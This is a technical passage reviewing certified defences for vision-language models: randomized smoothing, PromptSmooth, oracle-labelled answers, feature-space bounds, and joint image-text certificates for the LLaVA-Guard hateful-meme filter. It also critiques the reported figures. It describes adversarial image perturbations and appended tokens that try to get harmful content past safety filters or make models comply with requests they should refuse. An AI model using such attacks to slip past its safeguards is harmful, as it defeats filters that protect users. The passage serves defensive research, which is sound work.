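Improving the certificates themselves requires CLIP to recognize noisier images. *PromptSmooth*, by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, does this for medical VLMs by changing only the captions. It replaces the words around each class name with a few lists of numbers, called learned prompts, and adjusts them so that the model classifies noisy images correctly. Both encoders stay frozen, because retraining them would need large medical datasets, which are often private.

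The method has two parts. The few-shot part learns the prompts in advance from 16 labelled images per class, with noise added. At test time, the zero-shot part makes 100 noisy copies of each image and changes the prompts slightly so that the model becomes more confident in one answer across all the copies.

The table shows certified accuracy for PLIP, a model for microscope images of tissue, on a dataset with nine classes. Each test used 500 images and 10,000 noisy copies per image. For each radius, the table gives the best result from four noise levels.

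| Method | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten captions | 38.2% | 20.8% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Diffusion model in front | 49.0% | 41.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% |
| Few-shot prompts | 67.6% | 52.2% | 26.4% | 17.6% |
| Zero-shot prompts | 49.0% | 29.0% | 28.6% | 27.4% |
| Few-shot and zero-shot | 81.0% | 74.8% | 48.4% | 45.6% |

The last two rows are not valid certificates for the system as described. The theorem assumes that the same classifier labels the original image and every altered version of it. With zero-shot prompts, each image gets its own prompts, so an attacker who changes the image also changes the classifier. The certificate holds only if the system keeps the prompts it learned from the original, which it can't do when it receives only an altered image. Zero-shot learning also pushes the predictions for the noisy copies towards the same class, whether or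 not that class is correct. This would explain why accuracy in the zero-shot row hardly falls between radius 0.5 and 1.5.

Few-shot prompts do not have this problem, because they are the same for every image. They do much better than a diffusion model at small radii and about equally well at a radius of 1.0. Learning the prompts took 40 seconds, and certifying an image took about two seconds, compared with almost five minutes per image for the diffusion model.

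A high certified accuracy can also come from a classifier that ignores the image. With nine classes, a model that always gives the same answer scores about 11%, and no change to the image alters that answer. On chest X-rays with two classes (COVID or not), few-shot prompts reached 48.8% at radius 0.25. Always choosing the more common class would score at least 50% at any radius.

In a follow-up paper, *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025) acknowledge that changing only the text worked poorly under strong noise. They add learned prompts on the image side and report significantly higher certified accuracy. Their zero-shot version instead adapts the vision encoder to each test image, which raises the same objection as zero-shot prompts.

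### Turning a written answer into a label

Captions written in advance don't help when the model composes its own answer, so Seferis and colleagues pass each answer to a second model, which they call the oracle. For content moderation, the oracle labels each answer "harmful" or "harmless". The system adds noise to the image many times while keeping the prompt fixed, collects the VLM's answer each time, and counts the oracle's labels. The smoothing theorem applies again because there are only two possible labels.

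An oracle can mislabel answers, so Seferis and colleagues relate its counts to the true share of harmless answers. Write p for this true share, q for the share that the oracle labels harmless, and e for the oracle's error rate. They assume that the oracle is equally likely to err in either direction, which gives

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)\,e, \qquad p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

Suppose the lower confidence bound on q is 0.90 and the oracle's error rate e is 5%. Then p is at least 0.944, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius rises from 0.64 to 0.80. The correction raises the bound because errors of this kind pull the count towards one half, making the measured majority smaller than the true one. Seferis and colleagues prove that 0.90 is still a valid lower bound on p when e is unknown, as long as e is below one half.

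The argument assumes symmetric errors, but a real oracle may well miss harmful answers more often than it flags harmless ones. If 45% of the answers are harmless and the oracle misses a fifth of the harmful ones, it labels 45 + 11 = 56% harmless. With enough samples, the system would certify "harmless" even though most of the answers are harmful. The oracle's overall error rate here is 11%, far below the permitted 50%.

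Treating the VLM and the oracle as a single classifier removes the need for the assumption. The theorem then guarantees that the oracle's majority label will not change within the radius, however often the oracle errs. But it no longer guarantees that the label is correct.

Even with a perfect oracle, the certificate covers only the label. "The light is red" and "the light is green" are both harmless, so an attacker could switch the model from one to the other without violating the certificate. The certificate also doesn't make each answer safe. If 90% of the answers to noisy copies of the input are harmless, a system that shows the user one of them at random will show a harmful one 10% of the time.

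Seferis and colleagues describe a service robot with a fixed set of commands, such as moving forward or closing its gripper. If the model has to choose one of these commands, they can serve as the classes, and the certificate covers the model's whole output, which is the command the robot receives.

They also propose a version for free text, in which the oracle groups answers that mean the same thing. The program compares each new answer with the earlier ones and adds a vote to the matching group, or starts a new group if there is no match. It then returns an answer from the largest group.

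Using an oracle to group matching answers comes closest to certifying the content of a model's answers, but the groups are less well defined than ordinary classes. An oracle might match "a dog on grass" with both "a dog outdoors" and "an animal on grass", but not match those two with each other. The groups then depend on which answer came first, and an altered image might produce different groups, whereas the theorem needs a fixed rule that assigns each answer to a class. The proof about oracle errors covers only two kinds of answer, although Seferis and colleagues call the extension to more kinds straightforward.

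### How many answers does a certificate need?

Generating thousands of answers for each image is expensive. Seferis and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the radius lost by using n noisy copies instead of a larger number N:

$$\frac{R(n)}{R(N)} \approx \frac{1 - 1.64\,z/\sqrt{n}}{1 - 1.64\,z/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here z depends on α, the permitted chance of error, and is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The formula assumes that the winning label usually gets at least 70% of the votes. It predicts that 1,000 copies give 88% of the radius from 10,000 copies, and that 100 copies give 49%.

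The experiments used LLaVA 1.6, with the language model Gemma 2 as the oracle and σ = 0.5. The prompts were requests that a model should refuse, taken from an earlier study in which altered images made models comply. On average, using 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000 roughly halved the radius, as predicted, and reduced certified accuracy by about 15%. For one of the requests, the model gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy copies, so it could not get a certificate for "harmless". A handful of samples was enough to predict this, which would spare a defender a full run.

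The VLM can process many noisy copies in parallel. On four A100 GPUs, 50 copies took about 1.6 seconds, hardly longer than a single answer, while 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. Seferis and colleagues say that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough "with minimal loss". That seems to understate the loss in radius, which halves when the number of copies drops from 10,000 to 100. Still, a quick certificate with half the radius may be more useful than one that takes several minutes.

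### A bound on the features

Smoothing a whole VLM requires generating a full answer for every noisy copy of the image. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) smooths only the vision encoder, so the language model runs just once. Its certificate bounds how far an attacker can turn the encoder's features away from those of the clean image.

Write f for an encoder whose feature vectors have length 1. The smoothed encoder returns the average of the features over many noisy copies:

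$$\hat{f}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x+\eta)\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The Gaussian robustness score measures how well the features withstand noise. It is the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{S}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(f(x+\eta),\, f(x)\right)\right]\right)$$

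For every change δ with an ℓ2 size below σΦ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)), the theorem states that

$$\cos\left(\hat{f}(x+\delta),\, f(x)\right) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat{S}(x)) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

For example, suppose the average cosine under noise is 0.9, so the score is 0.95, and σ is 0.5. Then for any change of size 0.25, the cosine between the smoothed features of the altered image and the original features is at least 0.75. Xia and colleagues define the feature radius as the largest change for which this bound stays at or above 0.5. Here, the radius is 0.49.

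The proof follows the one for classifiers, with an average score in place of a share of votes:

1. Keep the clean features f(x) fixed, and give every possible image a score from 0 to 1 according to how closely its features match them.
2. Average this score over the noise around an image. At the clean image, the average is Ŝ(x).
3. Ask how fast the average can fall as the image changes. As in the proof for classifiers, the worst case has a flat boundary, with a score of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. A change of size ‖δ‖₂ therefore lowers Φ⁻¹ of the average by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ.
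4. Convert the average score back into an average cosine. This equals the inner product of f(x) with the smoothed features. Averaging vectors of length 1 never gives a longer vector, so dividing by the length to get the cosine cannot make a positive inner product smaller.

The worst case in the third step is an encoder whose features flip from identical to exactly opposite at the boundary. Real encoders are unlikely to do this, so the bound is probably loose.

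### The Gaussian Smoothness Booster

The theorem holds for any encoder, but it gives only a weak guarantee for one whose features change a lot under noise. Xia and colleagues therefore add two small networks around the frozen encoder, together called the Gaussian Smoothness Booster. A denoiser cleans each noisy copy before the encoder processes it, and a mapper then corrects the encoder's features. Both are trained to bring the features of noisy copies close to those of the clean image.

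The mapper must also keep the mean and spread of the features similar to those of clean images, because a language model behind the encoder was trained on such features. The theorem still applies to the combined encoder as long as the system rescales the corrected features to length 1.

Training used 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, and testing used 2,500 others from the same classes. The table gives the average feature radius for three vision encoders.

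| Encoder | σ = 0.25, no booster | σ = 0.25, booster | σ = 0.5, no booster | σ = 0.5, booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

With the booster, stronger noise increased the radius for all three encoders. Without it, stronger noise barely increased the radius or even reduced it, because the features deteriorated as fast as the noise grew. At σ = 0.5, 94% of the photographs had a CLIP feature radius above 0.25, but only 37% had one above 0.5.

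These radii are probably slightly too large. Xia and colleagues estimate the score from 10,000 noisy copies, but they don't describe a lower confidence bound for it, which a certificate based on sampling needs. The simplest such bound, with a 0.1% chance of error, would reduce the radius in the worked example from 0.49 to 0.41.

### From features to a class or a caption

A bound on features becomes a bound on an answer when the answer depends only on which candidate is most similar to the features. Let z be the clean feature vector, t_y the winning caption's vector and t_k a rival's, all of length 1. An attack succeeds if it turns the features so far that the rival becomes at least as similar as the winner. The closest direction to z in which the two captions tie has a cosine with z of

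$$\gamma_k = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(z\cdot t_y - z\cdot t_k)^2}{2\,(1 - t_y\cdot t_k)}}$$

If the theorem guarantees a cosine above γ_k for every rival, none of them can overtake the winner. With γ for the largest of these thresholds, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat{S}(x)) - \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\right)\right)$$

For classification, Xia and colleagues trained a small extra layer and one vector per class on the 5,000 photographs. They compared the certificates with ordinary randomized smoothing, using the same CLIP encoder and booster at σ = 0.5:

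| Certified accuracy | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-Space Smoothing | 86.7% | 79.0% | 72.6% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary smoothing | 86.8% | 79.0% | 73.3% | 63.2% | 53.0% |

The two methods do about equally well here, although only ordinary smoothing was corrected for sampling error. The booster matters far more than the choice of method. Without it, Feature-Space Smoothing certified only 6.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 46.7% with the denoiser alone and 29.8% with the mapper alone. These figures are for 50 classes, so they are not comparable with the results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in the previous section.

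Finding the right caption for a COCO photograph was much harder to certify. The next table shows how often CLIP, again with the booster, provably ranked a correct caption first. Without smoothing, it ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of clean images.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 51.9% | 19.6% | 16.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 45.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
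| 0.5 | 26.8% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.6% |

Xia and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tasks to the margins between candidates. Training pushed the class vectors apart, while many COCO captions describe similar scenes. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own class vector and 0.1 to the closest rival, and the two class vectors are at right angles. Then γ is 0.82, and the encoder from the worked example gets a certified radius of 0.15. With captions, the image might have a similarity of 0.30 to the best-matching caption and 0.25 to a rival, and the two captions might have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. Then γ is 0.997. The average cosine under noise is 0.9, which is below γ, so the image gets no certificate.

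Margins cannot explain all of the results, though. At σ = 0.5, 63.6% of ImageNet photographs had a certified class at radius 0.75, but only 0.8% had a feature radius that large. Xia and colleagues attribute this difference to margins too, arguing that features may move a long way without changing class. But γ can be below 0.5 only if every direction within 60 degrees of the image's features belongs to its class, and a sphere has room for at most two such regions. γ is therefore 0.5 or more for at least 48 of the 50 classes, and for those classes the class radius cannot exceed the feature radius if both use the same score. A more likely explanation is that the system measured the score for classification after the extra trained layer, whose output may be much more stable under noise.

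The caption test has no such layer, so its results are harder to explain. At σ = 0.25, 9.3% of COCO photographs had a certified caption at radius 0.5. By the same argument, almost all of these must also have a feature radius of at least 0.5, but none of the ImageNet photographs did, even though the booster had trained on ImageNet. In another test with CLIP at this noise level, the correct caption was certified to stay in the top five for 17.3% of images at radius 0.125, but to stay first for 19.6%. A caption that stays first also stays in the top five, so the top-five figure should not be lower. The low certified accuracy for captions is plausible, but the exact percentages need checking.

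### Why a feature bound does not certify the text

An MLLM's language model processes the features through many layers and writes one token at a time, rather than choosing the most similar caption from a list. No formula like the one for γ gives how far the features may move before a token changes, and one changed token may change all later ones. Xia and colleagues consider certifying the whole process too difficult and computationally demanding, so they certify the encoder and only test the written answers under attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that certification suits individual perception components best and that certifying text generation end to end remains challenging.

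A cosine of 0.5 is also a weak guarantee for this purpose. In one attack test by Xia and colleagues, LLaVA with a TeCoA encoder kept an average cosine of 0.67 between attacked and clean features, but the share of images it captioned correctly fell from 76% to 21%. Even a guaranteed cosine of 0.75 would allow the similarity between an image and an unrelated caption to rise from 0.2 to 0.80.

The certified results above concern one vector that summarizes the whole image, whereas LLaVA uses the features of 576 separate patches. A bound on all the patch features together would still allow large changes in a few of them. If all patches have feature vectors of equal length, an attacker could replace the vectors of 28 patches with unrelated ones and keep the overall cosine above 0.95. Those patches could contain the writing on a sign. The cosine also does not depend on the length of the features,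 which can affect what the language model writes.

Finally, the theorem applies to the exact average over all possible noise. In the MLLM tests, the system averaged only eight noisy copies of each image, which kept the extra time to 0.36 seconds. This gives a rough estimate of the exact average, so the features that reach the language model may lie outside the bound even if the theorem's conditions hold.

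## Can a certificate cover changes to image and text together?

The smoothing certificates above cover changes to the image while the text stays the same. An attacker who supplies both can change both at once, and separate certificates for image and text do not guarantee robustness to such combined changes. Joint certificates exist for systems that choose from a fixed list of labels, such as a safety filter that answers "safe" or "unsafe". In the main experiment, on hateful memes, they covered about three added tokens on average, largely because the threshold for calling a meme unsafe was very low.

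### Why two certificates do not add up

*Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of "Love the way you smell today", a friendly sentence that becomes hateful next to a picture of a skunk. Separate filters for text and images would pass both the sentence and the picture, and certificates for those filters would only guarantee that they still pass them after small changes. The filter therefore has to classify the image and text together, and the certificate has to cover that combined classification.

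Separate certificates for the image and the text do not cover changes to both together. Suppose a filter flags a post if it finds a threat in the caption or a weapon in the picture, and a certain post contains both. Changing only the picture or only the caption cannot get this post past the filter. Each certificate could therefore cover changes of any size to its own input, yet an attacker who removes both the threat and the weapon would still get through.

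Smoothed filters have the same problem, because both changes reduce the same margin. Suppose a filter labels 80% of the noisy copies of a pair "unsafe" and decides by majority. The image noise has σ = 1, and the text noise produces text A in 60% of the copies and text B in 40%. The attacker can move the image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.8 and can swap the shares of the two texts. The unsafe share stays at least 51.7% under the image change alone and at least 70% under the text change alone. Together, the changes could lower it to 47.7%, which is no longer a majority.

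The proof for images considers the worst possible classifier, which gives the original label to the noisy images whose probability the attack reduces by the largest factor. For an image-text pair, the probability after the attack divided by the probability before it is the product of the image's ratio and the text's ratio. The worst classifier's cut-off for the image therefore depends on the text. In the example, the cut-off lies 1.35 from the original image in the direction of the attack when the text is A, but 0.34 when the text is B.

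Delattre and colleagues use a similar example with two texts to show that separate limits for text and image cannot reproduce this rule. (Their texts have ratios of 1 and a large number M, which is impossible, since the probabilities after the attack would add up to more than one. Ratios on either side of 1, as here, make the same point.)

### MMCert: a vote over random fragments

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) treats each input as a collection of elements, such as pixels or video frames. It draws a random subset from each input, classifies the subsets together, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. The attacker may change a limited number of elements in each input, by any amount.

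Write nᵢ for the number of elements in input i, kᵢ for the number drawn and rᵢ for the number changed. The chance that a draw contains no changed element is

$$Q = \prod_i \frac{\binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}}{\binom{n_i}{k_i}}$$

An attack can only affect the remaining draws, a share of 1 − Q. At worst, all of these switch from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the winner's lead by 2(1 − Q). If the lead is larger than this, the answer cannot change. (The exact theorem also has a tiny correction for rounding.)

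One test used MMCert to recognize emotions in video clips, each with 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames. The system drew 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames. If the attacker changes eight image frames and eight audio frames, Q is 61%, so the winner needs a lead of 78 points. MMCert certified more than 40% of the clips, while randomized ablation, an older method that draws from all the frames in one pool, certified none.

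The older method needed a lead of about 92 points here, but even a unanimous vote over the test's 100 draws can establish a lead of at most 87 points. More draws might have narrowed the gap between the two methods. The same limit explains why MMCert itself certified nothing at ten changed frames of each kind.

MMCert also did better at finding the road in pairs of colour and depth images. For both tests, Wang and colleagues trained the models on random fragments. Neither test paired images with text.

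### Hybrid smoothing: noise on both inputs

Delattre and colleagues keep the whole image-text pair and add noise to it. In the part of the text open to attack, they replace each token with a different random token with probability β (25% in the main tests). They add Gaussian noise to the image, then use a denoiser to clean it before it reaches the filter. The filter labels the pair unsafe if p, the share of noisy copies labelled "unsafe", exceeds a threshold τ.

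The attacker may change d tokens and move the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. The worst filter says "unsafe" whenever the combined ratio is at most some number t, which follows from

$$\sum_{z} P_{\text{before}}(z)\;\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{t}{\gamma(z)} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) = p$$

Here z runs over the possible noisy texts, and γ(z) is the ratio for text z. The smallest possible unsafe share after the attack is then

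$$p_{\text{worst}} = \sum_{z} P_{\text{after}}(z)\;\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{t}{\gamma(z)} - \frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

In the example with texts A and B, the first equation gives t = 1.43 and the second gives the 47.7%.

The image noise also makes the calculation easier. With text alone, many noisy texts have the same ratio, so there may be no cut-off that matches p. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) handles this for text filters by counting only a fraction of a tied group. Gaussian noise on the image breaks the ties, so exactly one cut-off t matches p. If the text stays the same, the result reduces to the Gaussian certificate for images.

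For a given d and ε, the procedure has six steps:

1. Draw noisy copies of the pair, count the "unsafe" labels and compute a lower confidence bound on p.
2. List the texts that the attacker could produce. With random replacement, only the number of changed tokens matters, so one representative text is enough.
3. For each listed text, find t from the first equation, using the lower bound for p.
4. Insert t into the second equation to get the worst unsafe share.
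5. Take the lowest result over all listed texts.
6. Certify the "unsafe" decision if this result is still above τ.

The program finds the certified image radius by searching for the largest ε that passes. It rounds each numerical step so that rounding can only make the radius smaller.

### Results on hateful memes

Delattre and colleagues tested LLaVA-Guard, a VLM that checks an image and a text against a written safety policy. They started from the Hateful Memes dataset, discarded captions that LLaVA-Guard flagged on their own, and used an image editor to remove the writing from the pictures. They kept the 400 pairs in which LLaVA-Guard passed the picture alone but flagged it together with its caption.

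The attacker could alter the image and append tokens to the text. The averages below cover the 100 pairs for which the text-only or the joint method certified at least one token.

| Certificate | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint certificate is nearly as strong as the separate ones. However, its average image radius and average text budget cannot be combined into one guarantee, because the image radius of 3.76 applies with a single appended token. The text average also covers only 100 of the 400 pairs. If the other 300 had no certified text budget, as the selection implies, the average over all 400 would be about 0.8 tokens.

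With three appended tokens and an image radius of 0.5, the filter had a certified accuracy of 38% at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1. With five or more, almost nothing could be certified. Each appended token survives the noise 75% of the time, and a text containing one almost never occurs among the noisy copies of the original, so the proof has to assume that the filter labels every such text "safe". The guarantee therefore rests only on copies in which the noise replaced every appended token, which are 25% of all copies for one token, 1.6% for three and 0.1% for five. Five tokens can be certified only if LLaVA-Guard labels at most two of the 10,000 noisy copies "safe".

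More text noise extends the budget but covers fewer pairs. With β = 0.1, the method certified 82% of the pairs, for 2.3 tokens on average. With β = 0.5, it certified 59%, for 4.0 tokens. (All the percentages in this comparison are whole seventeenths, so it probably used only 17 pairs or a small multiple.)

The noise applies only to the appended tokens, not to the original caption. But as Chen and colleagues point out, a deployed filter receives a single text with nothing marking where an attacker's addition begins, so they add noise to everything after the first ten tokens. The certificate for appended tokens requires a fixed boundary of this kind, such as the one between a developer's template and the user's input.

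When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the joint text budget fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text alone. In one meme, captioned "Look how many people love you", replacing "love" with "hate" can flip the label. It isn't obvious that a good filter should keep its label after that change. Chen and colleagues point out that if changing two tokens is enough to remove a text's harmful meaning, a text filter that always judges correctly has a radius of at most one.

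A full certificate, covering several text budgets, took about 500 seconds per image-text pair on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for an image certificate. Running LLaVA-Guard 10,000 times per set of noisy copies took almost all of this time. A shortcut took 44 seconds, but it lowered the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens.

Pairs that are harmless apart and harmful together may also be rare in other data. Only 7.5% of the 1,680 samples in MM-SafetyBench, a broader safety test, met this condition. Those samples had similar average budgets, at 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37. The theorem does not require this condition, so the method could also certify pairs in which the image or text is harmful by itself.

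### Fragments of a meme

Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert's approach on about 100 of the memes, drawing random subsets of text tokens and image patches. The average unsafe share fell from 100% to 12% when half of each input was kept, and to 3.3% when a tenth was kept. No pair got a certificate. Keeping all of one input and a fifth of the other did not help. The hateful meaning often depends on one word and one detail of the picture, and a random subset rarely contains both. Emotions in a video are easier to recognize from a subset because many frames show the same face.

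The test has two weaknesses. Unlike the models in the MMCert tests, LLaVA-Guard had apparently not been trained on fragments. The test must also have used a different threshold τ from the 0.0046% used elsewhere in the paper, because the average share was 12% and yet, according to the table, no pair exceeded τ.

The conclusion probably holds anyway. If a draw keeps half the elements, one changed element appears in half the draws, so the unsafe share must exceed 50% to survive a single change. The average share was well below this limit for every fraction tested.

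### How much of the radius comes from the threshold?

The certificates for image classifiers use a majority rule, which corresponds to τ = 0.5. Delattre and colleagues set τ to 0.000046, so their filter says "unsafe" if more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies look unsafe. For a change to the image alone, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right)$$

The second term is zero under a majority rule but adds 3.91σ to the radius under the low threshold. At σ = 1, a pair with an unsafe share of exactly one half therefore gets a radius of about 3.9 with the low threshold and zero with a majority rule.

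| Unsafe share p | Radius, majority rule | Radius, τ = 0.000046 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3.91 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 5.19 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 6.24 |

The average image-only radius of 3.99 in the experiment is hardly larger than this added term. (At σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote could not give more than 3.6, so the average must come from stronger noise, presumably σ = 1.)

The text budget depends on the threshold even more. With β = 0.25, the proof guarantees at most a quarter of the votes after one token is appended, so a majority rule could not certify robustness to even one appended token. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in six tests of text filters, where raising τ to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero.

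A low threshold is reasonable for a filter that should rarely miss anything, and the certificate is valid for the rule as stated. But the certificate guarantees only that the share of noisy copies labeled "unsafe" stays above 0.0046%, and a deployed filter has to detect such a small share by sampling. If the share is just above the threshold, a run with 10,000 noisy copies contains no "unsafe" label about 63% of the time.

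### False alarms on harmless pairs

A harmless pair triggers the filter if LLaVA-Guard mislabels more than about one in 22,000 of the pair's noisy copies. Testing 10,000 copies is not enough to show that a pair is below this threshold. Even if none of them is labeled "unsafe", the upper confidence bound on the unsafe share is 0.046%, ten times the threshold.

Delattre and colleagues took the threshold from Chen and colleagues, who had chosen it using harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of questions for chat models. Chen and colleagues caution that this does not independently estimate the false-alarm rate. It also provides little information about another model that receives noisy images as well as noisy text.

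The utility table in the hybrid smoothing paper does not fill this gap. At σ = 1 and β = 0.25, it reports a "smoothed accuracy" of 91.0% with noise on the appended tokens only and 32.9% with noise on the whole text. Accuracy without noise is exactly 100%, which suggests that the table covers only pairs that LLaVA-Guard had already flagged. If so, a filter that labeled every pair unsafe would also score 100%.

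The paper reports that Gaussian noise alone did not produce "unsafe" predictions, but a proper test would run the whole smoothed filter on harmless memes. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) describes suitable ones in its dataset, which pairs hateful memes with harmless variants that have a different image or caption. These variants make up 40% of the standard evaluation sets, according to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020).

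### An attack on the smoothed filter

Delattre and colleagues also attacked 20 pairs, changing image and text in turn to raise the share of noisy copies labelled "safe". They ran the attack for 20 rounds and estimated the share from 1,000 copies.

| Attack budget | "Safe%" |
|---|---|
| Certified tokens and radius | 74.3 |
| Certified tokens, 1.5 times the radius | 75.3 |
| Certified tokens, 3 times the radius | 76.6 |
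| Two more tokens, certified radius | 76.4 |
| Four more tokens, certified radius | 90.2 |

The paper describes the "Safe%" column in two incompatible ways. It first defines the column as the share of trials in which the "safe" probability exceeded the decision threshold. An attack breaks the certificate only if it raises that probability above 99.995%, so under this definition about three-quarters of the attacks would have succeeded within the certified budget, which the theorem rules out. The paper then compares the percentages themselves with 99.995%, as if they were average "safe" probabilities, and this reading fits the theorem.

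On that reading, about 26% of the noisy copies were still labeled "unsafe" after an attack within the certified budget. That is more than 5,000 times the threshold, but a majority rule would have labeled the average pair "safe". The attack had a large effect, since a pair with even one certified token must start with more than 75% of its copies labeled "unsafe".

The test cannot prove that the certificate is correct or measure how tight it is. With 1,000 copies, the expected number of "unsafe" labels at the threshold is only 0.046, so the estimate cannot distinguish a pair just above the threshold from one just below it. An average over 20 pairs can also hide individual failures. Tripling the image budget made almost no difference, possibly because the search was too weak to use the larger budget.

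Chen and colleagues found signs of this problem in text filters. Their attack could append 20 tokens to a harmful request, enough to change its meaning, yet the randomized filters still refused more than 60% of the requests. They conclude that the randomness obstructed the attack's search and that the filters were probably much less robust than they appeared in the test.

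## How far are certified guarantees from measured resistance?

Certificates and attacks are usually measured in different norms. Smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, such as 0.5, while most attacks on VLMs have an ℓ∞ budget, such as 8/255. Converted to ℓ2, the largest perturbation this budget allows is about 24 times the certified radius. Smoothed models often keep working under attacks far beyond their certified radius. Either the proof understates their robustness or the attack was too weak to find the failures.

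### Converting between the norms

If an attacker changes each of an image's d colour values by ε, the change has an ℓ2 length of

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

A 224×224 colour image has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. If each value can change by up to ε = 8/255, or 0.0314, the total change can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d = 12.2. An ℓ2 radius R covers all ℓ∞ changes up to R/√d. For R = 0.5, this is 0.5/388 = 0.0013, or 0.33/255.

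Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove a general version of this conversion for any pair of norms. Some changes larger than the converted size lie outside the certified region. The certificate doesn't cover them, so an attack may or may not exist there.

Spread evenly over every colour value, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of about a third of a step, which an 8-bit image cannot represent. The same radius covers changing 11% of the values by one step each, or a patch of 9×9 pixels by 8 steps. Changing every value by one step has an ℓ2 length of 1.52. At a radius of 1.5, the best smoothing method in the ImageNet comparison above certified about 40% of the photographs, so even the smallest ℓ∞ budget for an 8-bit image is hard to certify.

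The conversion depends on the size of the image:

| Image | ℓ2 length of 8/255 on every value | ℓ∞ change covered by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (CIFAR-10) | 1.7 | 2.3/255 |
| 224×224 | 12.2 | 0.33/255 |
| 336×336 (LLaVA-1.5) | 18.3 | 0.22/255 |

The relevant image size is the one at which the system adds noise. Nirala and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 224×224 before adding noise, so the 224×224 row applies to their radii.

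The meaning of a certified radius also depends on the scale of the pixel values. The table assumes values from 0 to 1. Diffusion models use a scale from −1 to 1, where a radius of 0.5 equals 0.25 on the table's scale and covers changes of up to 0.16/255 in every pixel value at 224×224. After CLIP's preprocessing, which Nirala and colleagues used in their main experiments, a radius of 0.5 equals about 0.13 and covers changes of up to 0.09/255. Two papers can both report a radius of 0.5 when one guarantee is almost four times as large as the other.

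### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ budgets

The changes within an ℓ2 radius form a ball, and those within an ℓ∞ budget form a cube. To cover the whole cube, the ball has to reach the corners, where each of the d values changes by the full budget, so its radius must be at least √d times that budget.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that a different kind of noise might suit other norms. For ℓ∞, two results from 2020 largely rule this out. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered any symmetric, continuous noise that a program draws independently for each colour value with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has a vote share of p₁ (at least one half) and the runner-up has p₂, no proof based only on these shares can certify an ℓ∞ radius larger than

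$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right)$$

Their proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all d colour values. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so the noise in the total grows only with √d. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the total by εd. At σ = 1, an attack of 8/255 on a 224×224 image shifts the total by 12.2 standard deviations, which easily overturns the vote. Real classifiers do not work this way, but a proof that uses only the votes cannot rule out such a classifier.

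The next table applies this limit to a 224×224 image and a budget of 8/255, assuming all remaining votes go to one other class. It compares the limit with the Gaussian noise that the standard certificate would need.

| Votes for the winner | Gaussian noise needed, σ | Any independent noise, σ at least |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18.0 | 8.6 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 5.2 | 1.7 |

The full range from black to white is 1, so even the last row requires stronger noise than any of the ImageNet tests above used. Even with 10,000 copies and a unanimous vote, Gaussian noise would need σ = 3.8.

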